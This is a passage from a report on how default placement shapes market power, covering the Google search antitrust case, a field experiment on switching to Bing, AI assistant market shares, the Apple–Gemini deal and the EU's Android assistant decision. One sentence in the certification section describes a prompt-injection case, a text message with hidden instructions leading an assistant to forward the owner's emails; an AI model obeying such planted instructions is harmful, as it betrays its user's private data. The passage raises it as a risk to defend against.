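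For inference, Besanson and Celani propose sending identical requests through a laboratory's own app and through the service it sells to developers, then comparing speed and error rates. They suggest investigating any difference of more than about 15% that lasts a week without a documented reason. The test needs to allow for innocent reasons the laboratory's app may be faster, such as running in the same building as the model.

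Such a test would have helped in the spring of 2026, when developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse shortly before its successor came out. Some suspected Anthropic of moving compute to other projects, which the company denied. Besanson notes that the complaints would fit a laboratory starting to exploit customers who could no longer easily leave, but would equally fit a shortage of capacity or a change in how people were using the model. Repeating the comparison once capacity was plentiful would help separate these explanations, because a shortage could no longer account for a decline in quality.

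## What defaults did in web search

Google has paid for default placement for about two decades, so web search is the best market for studying the effects of controlling distribution. Google's critics and the judge who ruled against it accept that Google is a very good search engine. The dispute is over how much of its market position comes from the defaults.

### What the court found

In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany search results. Google handled 80% of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was almost 95%. Bing, in second place, had about 6%. In 2021 Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion for default placement, nearly four times all its other search costs combined.

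The contracts covered about half of American queries, made up of 28% from Apple's devices, about 19% from Android phones and about 2% from smaller browsers such as Firefox. A further 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves. Google is the default there without paying anyone, because it owns Chrome.

The additional queries also gave Google more data. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and in 13 months it collected as much user data as Bing did in more than 17 years. It uses the data to decide which pages to store and how to rank them. Judge Mehta concluded that the contracts had kept rivals from reaching the scale they needed to compete.

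Mehta thought contracts only partly explained Google's dominance. He credited the company with hiring thousands of skilled engineers and building "the industry's highest quality search engine", and he accepted that its partners valued that quality when they chose Google.

Mehta's evidence that defaults also mattered came partly from Edge, Microsoft's browser, where Bing is the default and handled about 80% of queries. Some Edge users may like Microsoft's products, but he did not believe this alone could explain a share so far above Bing's 6% overall. Google staff estimated in 2020 that the company would lose 60% to 80% of its queries on Apple's mobile devices if Apple replaced it as the default.

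Neither figure isolates the effect of a default. People who dislike Bing may also avoid Edge, so Edge's users may not be typical, and Google's estimate was an untested forecast. The rise from 80% to nearly 90% doesn't isolate the effect either, because Google already had paid defaults in 2009, having shared revenue with Apple since 2005, and the following decade also brought the shift to phones.

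Mehta did not need to separate the two causes, because the test under American law is whether the conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly. He found that it was. On appeal, Google disputes that its browser contracts were exclusive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that the ruling should stand even if Google is right about those contracts.

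Other participants in the appeal want better evidence about what would have happened without the payments. In the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Amicus Brief to D.C. Circuit Court in United States v. Google* (2026), scholars including the economist David Teece told the court in May that nobody can reliably predict market outcomes from market structure alone. They listed field experiments among the methods that could help, and economists had already run one on search.

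### An experiment on 2,354 people

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited Americans in spring 2024 through Prolific, an online panel of paid survey takers. A browser extension recorded which search engine participants used on their desktop or laptop computers, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final analysis includes 1,461 of the 2,354 people who installed the extension. It leaves out those who rarely searched, had no single main search engine, skipped the second survey or removed the extension early.

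Before the experiment, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches, nearly all of them in Chrome. The researchers assigned these Google users to groups at random.

| Group | What its members experienced | People in the final analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Saw instructions for changing their bookmarks | 52 |
| Active choice | Had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, then followed steps to set it | 149 |
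| Default change | Received an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, and no instructions afterwards | 136 |
| Paid trial | Received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose a default again | 1,059 |

The remaining 65 people used Bing. Half of them made an active choice and the other half received $10 offers to try Google.

Comparing the groups helps separate several reasons people stay with Google. An active choice deals with forgetfulness and the effort of finding the right setting, but it teaches people who have never used Bing nothing about it. People in the paid trial face the same choice after two weeks of using Bing, so any difference between them and the active-choice group should come from that experience. People in the default-change group also get some experience of Bing, but they aren't asked to choose again. If they are more likely to stay with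 Bing than people in the paid trial, inertia is a likely reason.

### What people did

Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference to Google users. Only 1.2% moved to Bing, or about two people in a group of 149. The estimate is imprecise, but even if the true rate were four times as high, nearly everybody would have stayed. Bing users were more likely to switch, with 14% moving to Google. Studies of real choice screens in Europe have also found small effects.

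The paid trial led many more people to choose Bing than the active choice did. Of the Google users offered $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted. When the payments ended, they had to choose a default again, so nobody could stay with Bing through inattention, and 33% of those who had switched kept it. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the paid-trial group, including those by people who had declined the money, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group.

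People in the default-change group had to use Bing for only two days, and 81% agreed to do so. Among those who agreed, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those asked why they were still using Bing, about 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep using it.

Across the whole default-change group, including people who refused the $10, Bing's share settled at about 40%, compared with 22% in the paid trial. More people took the shorter offer, which explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably came from people who would have gone back to Google if asked.

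During the two-week trial, Bing's share of searches was 31% among Google users offered $1 to switch, 64% among those offered $10, and 74% among those offered $25. So about three in ten Google users would switch for $1, while about a quarter would not switch for $25. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. That 21-cent drop makes a large difference to how many people choose Bing because so many are close to indifferent.

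The participants sign up for paid surveys, so they may be unusually willing to change their habits for a dollar. The share who would switch for $1 is probably lower in the general population. If fewer people are nearly indifferent between search engines, trying Bing would also win over fewer of them.

### Learning about Bing or getting used to it

Allcott and colleagues conclude that defaults help Google mainly by keeping its users from finding out what Bing is like. A search engine is what economists call an experience good, because people have to use it to judge its quality. On this account, most Chrome users would still choose Google if asked, but they underestimate Bing, and the default gives them no reason to try it.

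The survey answers support this. Google users who took the $10 trial compared the overall quality of the two search engines before and after, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Their average rating moved from −1.43 to about −0.9, closing roughly a third of the gap. Among those who actively chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Bing users who tried Google learned much less, probably because most of them already knew Google.

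But 57% of the people who kept Bing also said they had got used to it, which is different from discovering that it is good. Another part of the experiment suggests that habit matters. For half of the people offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary links on each page of Bing results, so that the worst matches came first. People noticed the difference in quality. They clicked the top link in about 8% of searches instead of 24%, and they rated the relevance of Bing's links about as low as they had before trying it. Yet Bing's later share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that was statistically indistinguishable from zero but could have been as large as nine points.

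If people had stayed with Bing because they discovered its results were good, making the results worse should have driven more of them away. Blocking most of the ads on Bing also had no detectable effect on its share. Mehta similarly found from Google's internal tests that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

A search engine can still strongly influence which results its users click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a separate experiment with more than 80 people and about 57,000 searches, in which moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%. The reversed-results test suggests that few users leave when a search engine ranks results badly.

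Allcott and colleagues accept that habit could explain part of what they found. When they re-estimated their model on the assumption that people form habits rather than learn, the predicted market shares hardly changed. But the distinction matters for whether Google's users are making a mistake. If they have wrong beliefs about Bing, better information would make them better off. If they are used to Google, they are right that it suits them now, though many would say the same of Bing after using it for a few weeks.

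### Simulating other defaults

The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of the American desktop market, in which people choose between Google and Bing. The share of people who use the search engine that is not their default is

(1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never think about their search engine, Δ is how much better or worse people believe the alternative is, and σ is again the cost of switching. S is the fraction of attentive people who would choose the alternative, given Δ, σ and their personal tastes. The default search engine can therefore have a high share because it is better, because people underrate its rival, because switching is a nuisance, or because many people never consider it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that φ is 34% and that the cost of switching is close to zero.

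The table gives the results for several changes to the market. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, measured here in dollars per user per year.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Bing's share | Change in consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 11.1% | $0 |
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs | 75.8% | 24.2% | +$5.92 |
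| Correct mistaken beliefs only | 79.7% | 20.3% | +$0.32 |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default on every browser | 50.1% | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | 25.9% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | 11.1% | +$0.01 |

If every friction were removed, Bing's share would more than double, but Google would still have about three-quarters of the market. On these estimates, defaults, and the unfamiliarity with other search engines that they maintain, account for about 13 percentage points of Google's 89% share. People's preference for Google accounts for most of the rest.

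Removing the frictions together does more than removing them separately. A Chrome user may both underrate Bing and never look at the settings, so correcting only one problem leaves the other in place. A choice screen does so little by itself because it makes people pay attention while they still underrate Bing.

Almost all of the $5.92 gain goes to Edge users. Each would gain about $42 a year, compared with 61 cents for each Chrome user, because many Edge users prefer Google but have never changed the default. This result conflicts with the usual view of the case, that Google's defaults do the harm, but it rests on only 65 Bing users. The same simulation also weakens Mehta's evidence from Edge. Removing all frictions raises Google's share on Edge only from about 22% to 34%, so most people who still use Edge seem to prefer Bing.

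Making Bing the default everywhere moves far more people than a choice screen does. On Chrome, the 34% who never think about their search engine would stay with Bing. About 18% of the others would prefer it once they had used it, which adds 12 percentage points (0.66 × 18). Bing would therefore have about 46% of Chrome users and Google 54%.

The loss is large because some of the people who never change back strongly prefer Google. Allcott and colleagues capped the strength of anyone's preference at $25 per two weeks, the largest payment they had offered. With a cap of $50, the loss rises from about $73 to about $110 a year. They also assume that people who strongly prefer Google are as likely to be inattentive as anyone else. If those people were more likely to change back, the loss would be smaller. The researchers reject that possibility because few people would then have stayed with Bing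 merely out of inertia after the default change, and many did.

This simulation is a poor guide to what would happen if a court banned Google's payments for default status. Allcott and colleagues treat it as an approximation of such a ban because they expect Bing to outbid the other search engines. But Google does not pay for the default on Chrome, which most people in the experiment used, so a ban would leave Google as the default for them. The simulation is closer to an order forbidding Google to be the default anywhere.

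The combination of a temporary default and a choice screen does best in the model. People try Bing and then choose a search engine, and Google loses about 15 percentage points of market share at almost no cost to users. The researchers assume that browsers return to Bing every six years, when people replace their computers, and they admit that such a rule would be hard to implement. In a ProMarket article about an earlier version of the paper, they put Google's loss under this policy at 17 points and the annual cost of making Bing the default everywhere at $70.92, so revisions to the paper have changed little.

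The model doesn't allow for Google showing fewer ads, or Microsoft investing more in Bing, once the two are more evenly matched, though either might help users. Hovenkamp, whose theoretical model does include ads, also finds that giving the weaker search engine the default everywhere makes consumers worse off. The result is more favourable when the weaker engine has the default on only one browser. Users of that browser usually lose, but the leader has to compete harder for people on all the others, and their gain can outweigh the loss. A regulator relying on his model would want the smaller rivals to have some defaults, and would be wary of banning default agreements altogether.

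### What more data is worth

The experiment's results differ most from the court's findings on the role of data. Mehta treated the data that Google gets from its defaults as a central reason why rivals could not catch up, but in the simulation, sharing Google's data has almost no effect.

To estimate the value of data, Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's records for 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year. For the next year, they tracked how often people clicked the top result for each term, a common measure of whether a search engine has found the right page. Clicks can also change because the searchers change. People who search for a news story on the first day, for example, are keener to read about it than those who search later. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing changing its top result.

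The top result got better as more people searched for a term, but each improvement took more data than the last. Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling in searches adds roughly half a percentage point to the click rate. Nine times as many queries is a little more than three doublings, so a large difference in data produces a modest difference in results. The researchers calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Earlier studies suggest similar gains. One found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches for a term raised the click rate by about two percentage points, compared with the 1.5 implied by Allcott and colleagues' estimates.

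Users also respond little to better results, and most Google users would never see improvements to Bing because they don't use it. In a model where each search engine improves as it gains users, the effects of the other policies are only about 1% larger.

The loop in Hovenkamp's model therefore seems weak in desktop search today. Defaults still have lasting effects, but mainly because they determine which search engine people come to know.

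The data estimate is less certain than the rest of the study, and the researchers call it speculative. They looked only at new search terms and had to extrapolate to common ones. Nearly 39% of Bing searches are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year, and extra data should help most with those. Bing also already has many years of data, so the estimate is weak evidence about a new company that has almost none, which may be the kind of competitor that Google's defaults did most to keep out.

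### Other experiments, and the missing evidence from phones

Vásquez Duque (2022) had already compared default and active choices of search engine among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to Allcott and colleagues, he also found that an active choice made little difference to market shares, and that mistaken beliefs about other search engines contributed significantly to Google's lead. His participants chose in a survey, whereas Allcott's made real choices and lived with them for weeks. The agreement between the two methods makes the finding about active choice more credible.

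Mozilla's researchers reached a more encouraging conclusion about choice screens in 2023, finding that the screens could influence which browser people picked and that the order and presentation of the options mattered. Two differences probably explain most of the disagreement. Mozilla tested browsers rather than search engines, and people may have weaker views about browsers. Its participants also used a simulated device, so the study measured their clicks but not which browser they were still using a month later. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, would stand to gain from such screens.

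Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment only on desktop and laptop computers, because they could not run parts of it on phones. This is its most serious limit as evidence about the Google case, since the largest payments went to Apple and most of the queries the contracts covered came from phones. Switching may be harder on phones, especially when the search bar is part of the operating system.

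Chrome users may also differ from people who search in Safari on an iPhone. Windows and Mac computers come with a different browser, so most of the Chrome users had probably installed it themselves. They may pay more attention to such settings than the average phone owner, which would make the experiment understate the power of defaults on phones. They may also be more attached to Google, in which case a rival could win Safari users more easily.

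The participants were also younger (36 on average, against 48), better educated and richer than American adults as a whole. Reweighting by age, income and education left the main results much the same, but it cannot correct for traits the researchers did not measure. Few participants seem to have taken part on employer-managed computers, which often have Edge and Bing set as defaults.

Three of the researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, have worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Gentzkow, has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funds. Microsoft supplied the Bing data but had no right to review the paper, according to the researchers' disclosure in ProMarket. The researchers registered their plan for the main results before collecting any data, which limits how much anyone could have steered the findings. Allcott and Gentzkow have since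 filed a brief in the Google appeal, and Salz, another of the researchers, has joined a separate brief by economics and business professors.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an ongoing experiment meant to fill the gap on phones, with six groups on desktop computers and nine on iPhones. They had begun collecting data when they wrote, shortly after the remedy ruling of September 2025, but had no results yet.

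On iPhones, participants run a Shortcut, a small automated program that can change Safari's default search engine. They then export their browsing history so that the researchers can see which search engines they used. Some have to change the default and keep the new one for at least seven days, while others may change it back at once. Some receive information about DuckDuckGo, a search engine that emphasises privacy. Three groups choose a default from a list, which includes Google as usual for one group, puts it last for another and omits it for the third. For a fourth group, the Shortcut sets DuckDuckGo as the default without offering a choice.

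The list without Google should show how many people will go out of their way to get it back. The group that the Shortcut switches to DuckDuckGo is the closest test of what would happen if Apple changed the iPhone's default, so it offers a rough check on Google's forecast of losing 60% to 80% of its queries. This test may understate the effect, because people who have just run a program that changes their search engine know it has changed, while many iPhone owners would not notice if Apple did it for them.

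## Whether the search pattern is repeating in AI assistants

In web search, Google had both the best-known product and most of the defaults, so it took a field experiment to separate the effects of the two. Among AI assistants, ChatGPT took the lead without any defaults, while Google, Microsoft and Meta could each show an assistant to hundreds of millions of people who had not sought one out. If distribution works as it did in search, these three companies' assistants should gain on ChatGPT and keep those gains.

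### The numbers since 2024

OpenAI put its share of the American market at about 85% in December 2024. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million and Gemini 140 million. So Gemini received less than an eighth as many queries as ChatGPT, even though Google already controlled Android and Chrome.

Gemini then grew quickly. Its app had about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 (林, 2026, *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*). SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives 650 million for that October and a billion for 11 August 2026. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had reached a billion in May 2026 (Gulf News, *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*).

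ChatGPT and Gemini were not as close as the August announcements made them look, because Google's billion includes anyone who opened Gemini once in a month. OpenAI now prefers to count weekly users, and had a billion in July. By late September it had 1.2 billion, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). But ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, which PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes to stronger competition and a backlash against the GPT-5 model in the autumn of 2025.

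Traffic to the assistants' websites can be compared over a longer period. Momentic, a marketing agency, uses estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb to compile each assistant's share of visits to the seven largest assistants. Five of the seven are in the table.

| Assistant | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
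| Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Copilot | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

ChatGPT lost share as Gemini and Claude grew, though it still drew between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits every month from July 2025 to October 2026. Gemini's share peaked at 28.6% in June 2026 and then fell for four months in a row.

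The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 10,000 for a monopoly, is about 5,600 for the seven shares in October 2025 and 4,000 a year later. Google's share of American search queries would give about 8,000 on its own. The market for assistants is therefore still concentrated, but it has become less so, unlike search, where the leader's share rose from 80% to nearly 90%.

Website visits leave out apps, which matter more for an argument about phones, but app figures show much the same decline. ChatGPT's share of app users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to data from the research firm Apptopia in Fortune (2026). Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4% and Gemini at 27.7% at the end of May. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported this as ChatGPT's first drop below half, though Apptopia's data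 already had it below 50% in January.

### Why Gemini grew

One explanation is that Google's models got better. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* found that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in late November 2025, just after Google released a new model. Google's image generator, nicknamed Nano Banana, had already attracted people that autumn. According to Sensor Tower figures in ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*, Gemini's monthly users grew by 30% between August and November, compared with about 6% for ChatGPT.

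The timing is the best argument for this explanation. Google had owned Android and Chrome for well over a decade, so owning them can't explain why Gemini took off in late 2025 and not a year earlier. The stall in 2026 also supports it. Google lost no distribution that summer, and in August it added more by bringing Gemini to Chrome on Android phones, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). Its next large models, released in late September and October, went only to selected partners at first.

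The other explanation is placement. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes Gemini's rise to Google's own products, including Search, Android and the Workspace office programs. Some of the effect doesn't appear in the user numbers. Google's count of a billion users excludes Gemini's features in Gmail and Google Docs, as well as AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, which has separately passed a billion monthly users.

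But Similarweb's own phone data fit this explanation badly. Gemini's app grew the slowest of ChatGPT's challengers on American phones between June 2025 and May 2026. Gemini started from a larger base, which makes fast growth harder, but phones are where Google's placement should help most.

The figures for individual countries are also mixed. If Android were the main reason people use Gemini, Gemini should do best where Android phones are most common. In September 2026 it had 44.8% of website visits in Italy, 43.5% in Vietnam and 43.0% in Turkey, but only 14.3% in Britain and 12.5% in Australia, where many more people own iPhones. India and Japan do not fit this pattern. Gemini had 20.2% in India, where nearly every phone runs Android, and 35.5% in Japan, where iPhones are popular. Countries also differ in language, income and promotions, and website visits are an indirect measure of phone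 use.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a July 2026 survey of Americans, gives a clearer sign of what placement may do. It found that 85.7% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, but 58.2% called ChatGPT their main assistant and only 25.4% named Gemini. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's users therefore made it their main tool, compared with one-third of Gemini's. About 32% of ChatGPT's users were on a paid plan, against 18% of Gemini's. The survey doesn't identify the reason. People coming across Gemini in a search bar would produce this pattern, but so would ChatGPT's long head start.

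Those figures also show how many people use both. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work and Gemini for quick questions on a phone is harder to lock in than someone who uses only one search engine. But some people may use several assistants because they are dissatisfied with one and want to replace it. Among the Claude users surveyed by Awan and colleagues, those who used more assistants liked Claude less.

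Better models and placement probably worked together, in which case the timing is less informative than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that placement gets 500 million people to try an assistant and one in ten stays, giving it 50 million users. If a new model raises that to three in ten, the assistant gains 100 million users in a few months, and the gain appears to come entirely from the model. With the same model and the same rise in the share who stay, a competitor that can get only 50 million people to try its assistant gains 10 million.

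Comparing iPhone owners with Android owners around the November 2025 release would do more to separate the effect of model quality from the effect of placement. A better model should raise Gemini's use on both kinds of phone, but iPhone owners have to install it as an ordinary app, so any extra rise on Android would come mostly from placement. Google could make this comparison from its own records.

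### Copilot and Meta AI

Microsoft put its assistant, Copilot, into Windows, the Edge browser and its office programs, but Copilot still has 0.7% of website visits. Momentic warns that this understates Copilot's reach more than any other assistant's, because most people use it inside those products. Daily users of the consumer app nearly tripled in a year, and businesses were paying for 15 million seats, according to Windows Latest (2026). But The Next Web (*Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot*, 2026) calculates that only 3.3% of those who could have a paid seat do. It also reports that Microsoft has let people remove Copilot from Windows 11 since April 2026.

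Traffic to Copilot's website suggests that placement can bring people to an assistant without keeping them there. The site had 21.5 million American visits in February 2026 and between 40 and 48 million a month from March to June. About two-thirds of those visits ended after a single page. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was sending people there, which is more likely than a sudden rise in interest in Copilot. The surge ended in July, and in October the site had 21.9 million visits, about the same as in February.

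The American survey found a similar pattern. Between 77% and 79% of respondents had heard of Copilot, and about as many had heard of Claude. Roughly a third had used each in the past month. More of them named Claude than Copilot as their main assistant, although Anthropic has no operating system or office programs to build it into.

Copilot has long relied heavily on the same OpenAI models that made ChatGPT popular, so a poor model is not an obvious explanation for why it is less popular. Microsoft may have built a worse product around those models. Copilot also arrived after many people were used to ChatGPT, which is easy to open in a browser on Windows and works as well there as anywhere else.

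Copilot's case is puzzling because Bing, Microsoft's default search engine, does far better in Edge than elsewhere. The difference may be that people type into the address bar without thinking about which search engine will answer, so the default gets queries they were going to make anyway. But people have to decide to press a Copilot button, and someone who has decided to use an assistant may as well open the one they prefer.

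Similarweb found the same contrast within Google's own search engine. Use of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, has kept climbing, while AI Mode, which people have to choose, grew fast and then levelled off. If this is right, putting an assistant behind a button is a weak default, and the search pattern is more likely to repeat where an assistant answers automatically.

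Being a default did win Copilot some users. *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment*, by the survey company Morning Consult, finds that Copilot's most loyal users are people over 45, about a quarter of whom actively use it. Morning Consult thinks they found it through an employer or Windows and then formed a lasting habit. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that Copilot's visitors also tend to visit Bing, MSN and Microsoft's login page, and the OECD infers that Microsoft's other products drive much of Copilot's use.

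Meta has even wider distribution. In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day. It also said that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month (TheFly, *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*). Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* attributes the Meta AI figure to the assistant's place inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

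Many of those billion people can't have been using Meta AI much. Google estimated that it got just over 200 million queries a day, about a sixth as many as ChatGPT. Spread across a billion users, that is about six queries each a month, though this is only a rough guide because the query and user figures are seven months apart. In the American survey, Meta AI was about as well known as Claude and Copilot, but fewer people used it. Some respondents may have tapped the blue circle in WhatsApp without thinking of it as a separate assistant, and WhatsApp is less popular in the United States than in most large countries.

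Meta AI may yet do better, as its app was among the fastest-growing on American phones in the year to May 2026, according to Similarweb. So far, the experience of Copilot and Meta AI suggests that distribution can get almost everybody to see an assistant and a fair number to try it, but that regular use depends on something else. Neither case is much evidence about an assistant that can do things on a phone that its competitors can't.

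### What Apple bought from Google

Apple's agreement with Google resembles their search arrangement in that Google again supplies a service on the iPhone. In a joint statement in January 2026, the companies described a multi-year collaboration covering Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They said, however, that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on a private cloud that Apple controls. Apple said it had compared the available models and found Google's the most capable basis for its own.

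Neither Apple nor Google has published the contract, and the price of about $1 billion a year comes from press reports. It isn't clear how long the agreement lasts, whether Google learns anything from what people ask Siri, or whether Apple promised anything about competing assistants. Google may not have been able to ask Apple for much there, because the remedy in the search case forbids exclusive contracts for Gemini.

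Apple pays Google in AI, while Google pays Apple in search, but this doesn't show that Apple needs Google more in AI. A single payment can combine two prices. Suppose Apple owes Google $3 billion a year for the model, and Google owes Apple $2 billion a year for the right to supply it on more than a billion phones. Apple then pays $1 billion. It would pay the same amount if the model cost $1 billion and access to iPhone owners were worth nothing. An outsider who sees only the net payment can't tell which is true.

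The search contract makes this harder still because it is about twenty times as large as the Gemini deal. A small change in the share of search revenue that Google passes on to Apple could offset Apple's payment for Gemini or, in effect, double it.

The two agreements also put Google in different positions. iPhone owners who search see Google's page and get used to Google, while those who talk to Siri get used to Siri. Apple could replace Gemini with Claude or a model of its own, and most people would notice only if the answers got worse. For Apple, the Gemini agreement is therefore closer to buying chips than to selling a default. Apple keeps the users, and Google keeps Apple as a customer for as long as few other laboratories can offer a model as good at that price.

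The comparison with search would become much stronger if Google began paying Apple to show Gemini under its own name in Siri or to send Gemini certain questions.

### What an assistant needs from a phone

Apple can choose among model suppliers because it decides what an assistant can do on an iPhone. Google decides the same thing for Android. When someone driving home asks an assistant to order the usual dinner, the task requires all four functions Scott Morton lists.

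The assistant has to hear the request while the screen is off (invocation), look up "the usual" in the order history (context), and place the order in the delivery app (actions). It also needs some of the phone's processor and memory, and permission to run in the background (resources). If any of the four is missing, the driver has to pick up the phone.

Google has reserved many of these functions for Gemini, as Scott Morton and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* both report. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices. On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted two binding decisions under the Digital Markets Act. One specifies which functions Google must open and by when, and the other covers sharing search data.

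The decision covers eleven features.

| Kind of function | Features | Which of them may need certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invocation | A long press on the home button; a spoken wake word such as "Hey Google" | Neither |
| Context | Data that other apps store on the phone; unprompted suggestions based on what the user is doing; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Stored data and unprompted suggestions |
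| Actions | Tasks that other apps offer to assistants; operating an app the way a person would, in a hidden window; changing the phone's settings | All three |
| Resources | Google's models that run on the phone itself; running another company's models there; working in the background | None |

Reports differ on the number. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts twelve, because the Commission's April draft listed thirteen and the analysis finds that only proactive suggestions, such as showing a flight number when a friend asks for it, disappeared. The Commission now describes such suggestions as part of what it calls context-aware intelligence, so they survived in substance.

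The remaining difference is over access to Google's own services. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission renamed this feature "access to resources", but in the Commission's list that phrase is the heading for three other features. The list puts access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps under the tasks that apps offer to assistants. Eleven is therefore the better count, and it covers nearly everything in the draft.

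Google must open these features free of charge, on every manufacturer's Android phones in the EU, and they must work as well for other assistants as for Gemini. It can't require an assistant to be the phone's default before giving it access. When Google adds something new to one of the eleven features, other assistants must get it at the same time. Most of this is due with Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Support for several wake words at once, which would let people use one assistant for music and another for messages, for example, is due by 1 August 2028.

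Under the decision, phone makers can still choose the default assistant and sell that position, and the Commission lists this among the freedoms they keep. If the decision works, someone who installs Claude or ChatGPT on an Android phone will get an assistant that can do what Gemini does. But companies could still bid to be the default, as they did in search.

### Google's certificates

The five features in the last column of the table are the ones that let an assistant read a person's information and act on it. The Commission allows Google to set privacy, security and device integrity conditions for these features. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, and must accept applications from that day. Each assessment can take up to four weeks. Independent certifiers can also approve an assistant.

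Wolters Kluwer argues that this gives Google back much of the control that the rest of the decision takes away. A competitor can't match Gemini at the most useful tasks until it has a certificate, and Google approves the certifiers. Google may also suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious harm, and the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

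Some of the conditions are hard to check from outside. One requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Competent engineers could disagree about whether an assistant meets that standard, whereas they can test whether an Android function responds to a request from a competitor's app. In its earlier decision on Apple's devices, the Commission refused to let Apple judge which companies deserved access. Wolters Kluwer considers the two decisions inconsistent, and suggests that the Commission may see AI assistants as riskier than the headphones and watches that the Apple decision mostly covered.

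That seems a fair reason for treating them differently. An assistant that can read every message and operate every app poses a new kind of risk that headphones don't. Someone could send a text message containing hidden instructions, and a badly designed assistant might follow them and forward the owner's emails. The four-week limit also makes it harder for Google to delay competitors by doing nothing. The greater danger is that Google writes conditions that its own assistant meets by design but that a small company can meet only at great expense.

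Google and Apple both object that opening their systems threatens users' privacy, according to CNN's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). The experts CNN interviewed agreed that access by outside companies could be dangerous, though some doubted that privacy was Google's main reason for resisting. Citing a real risk can also protect a company's business, so it matters who decides when an assistant is safe enough.

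Apple's decision to hold back the new Siri in the EU, announced in June 2026, created a natural experiment. Since September, the new Siri has been built into iPhones in most of the world but not in the EU. If a built-in assistant takes users away from independent ones, growth in the use of ChatGPT and Claude on iPhones should have slowed more outside the EU than inside it since then. A small difference would suggest that people who have found an assistant they like don't care much which one comes with the phone. The comparison is imperfect because Europe still has the old Siri and other things change too, but it would test the effect of placement on phones more directly than anything so far.

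### Shut out of WhatsApp

Meta's treatment of rival chatbots on WhatsApp comes closest to outright exclusion. Businesses can connect their software to WhatsApp through a paid service, which lets an airline, for example, answer passengers' questions there. Makers of AI assistants used this service to offer general-purpose chatbots inside WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to forbid this, which left Meta AI as the only general assistant in the app.

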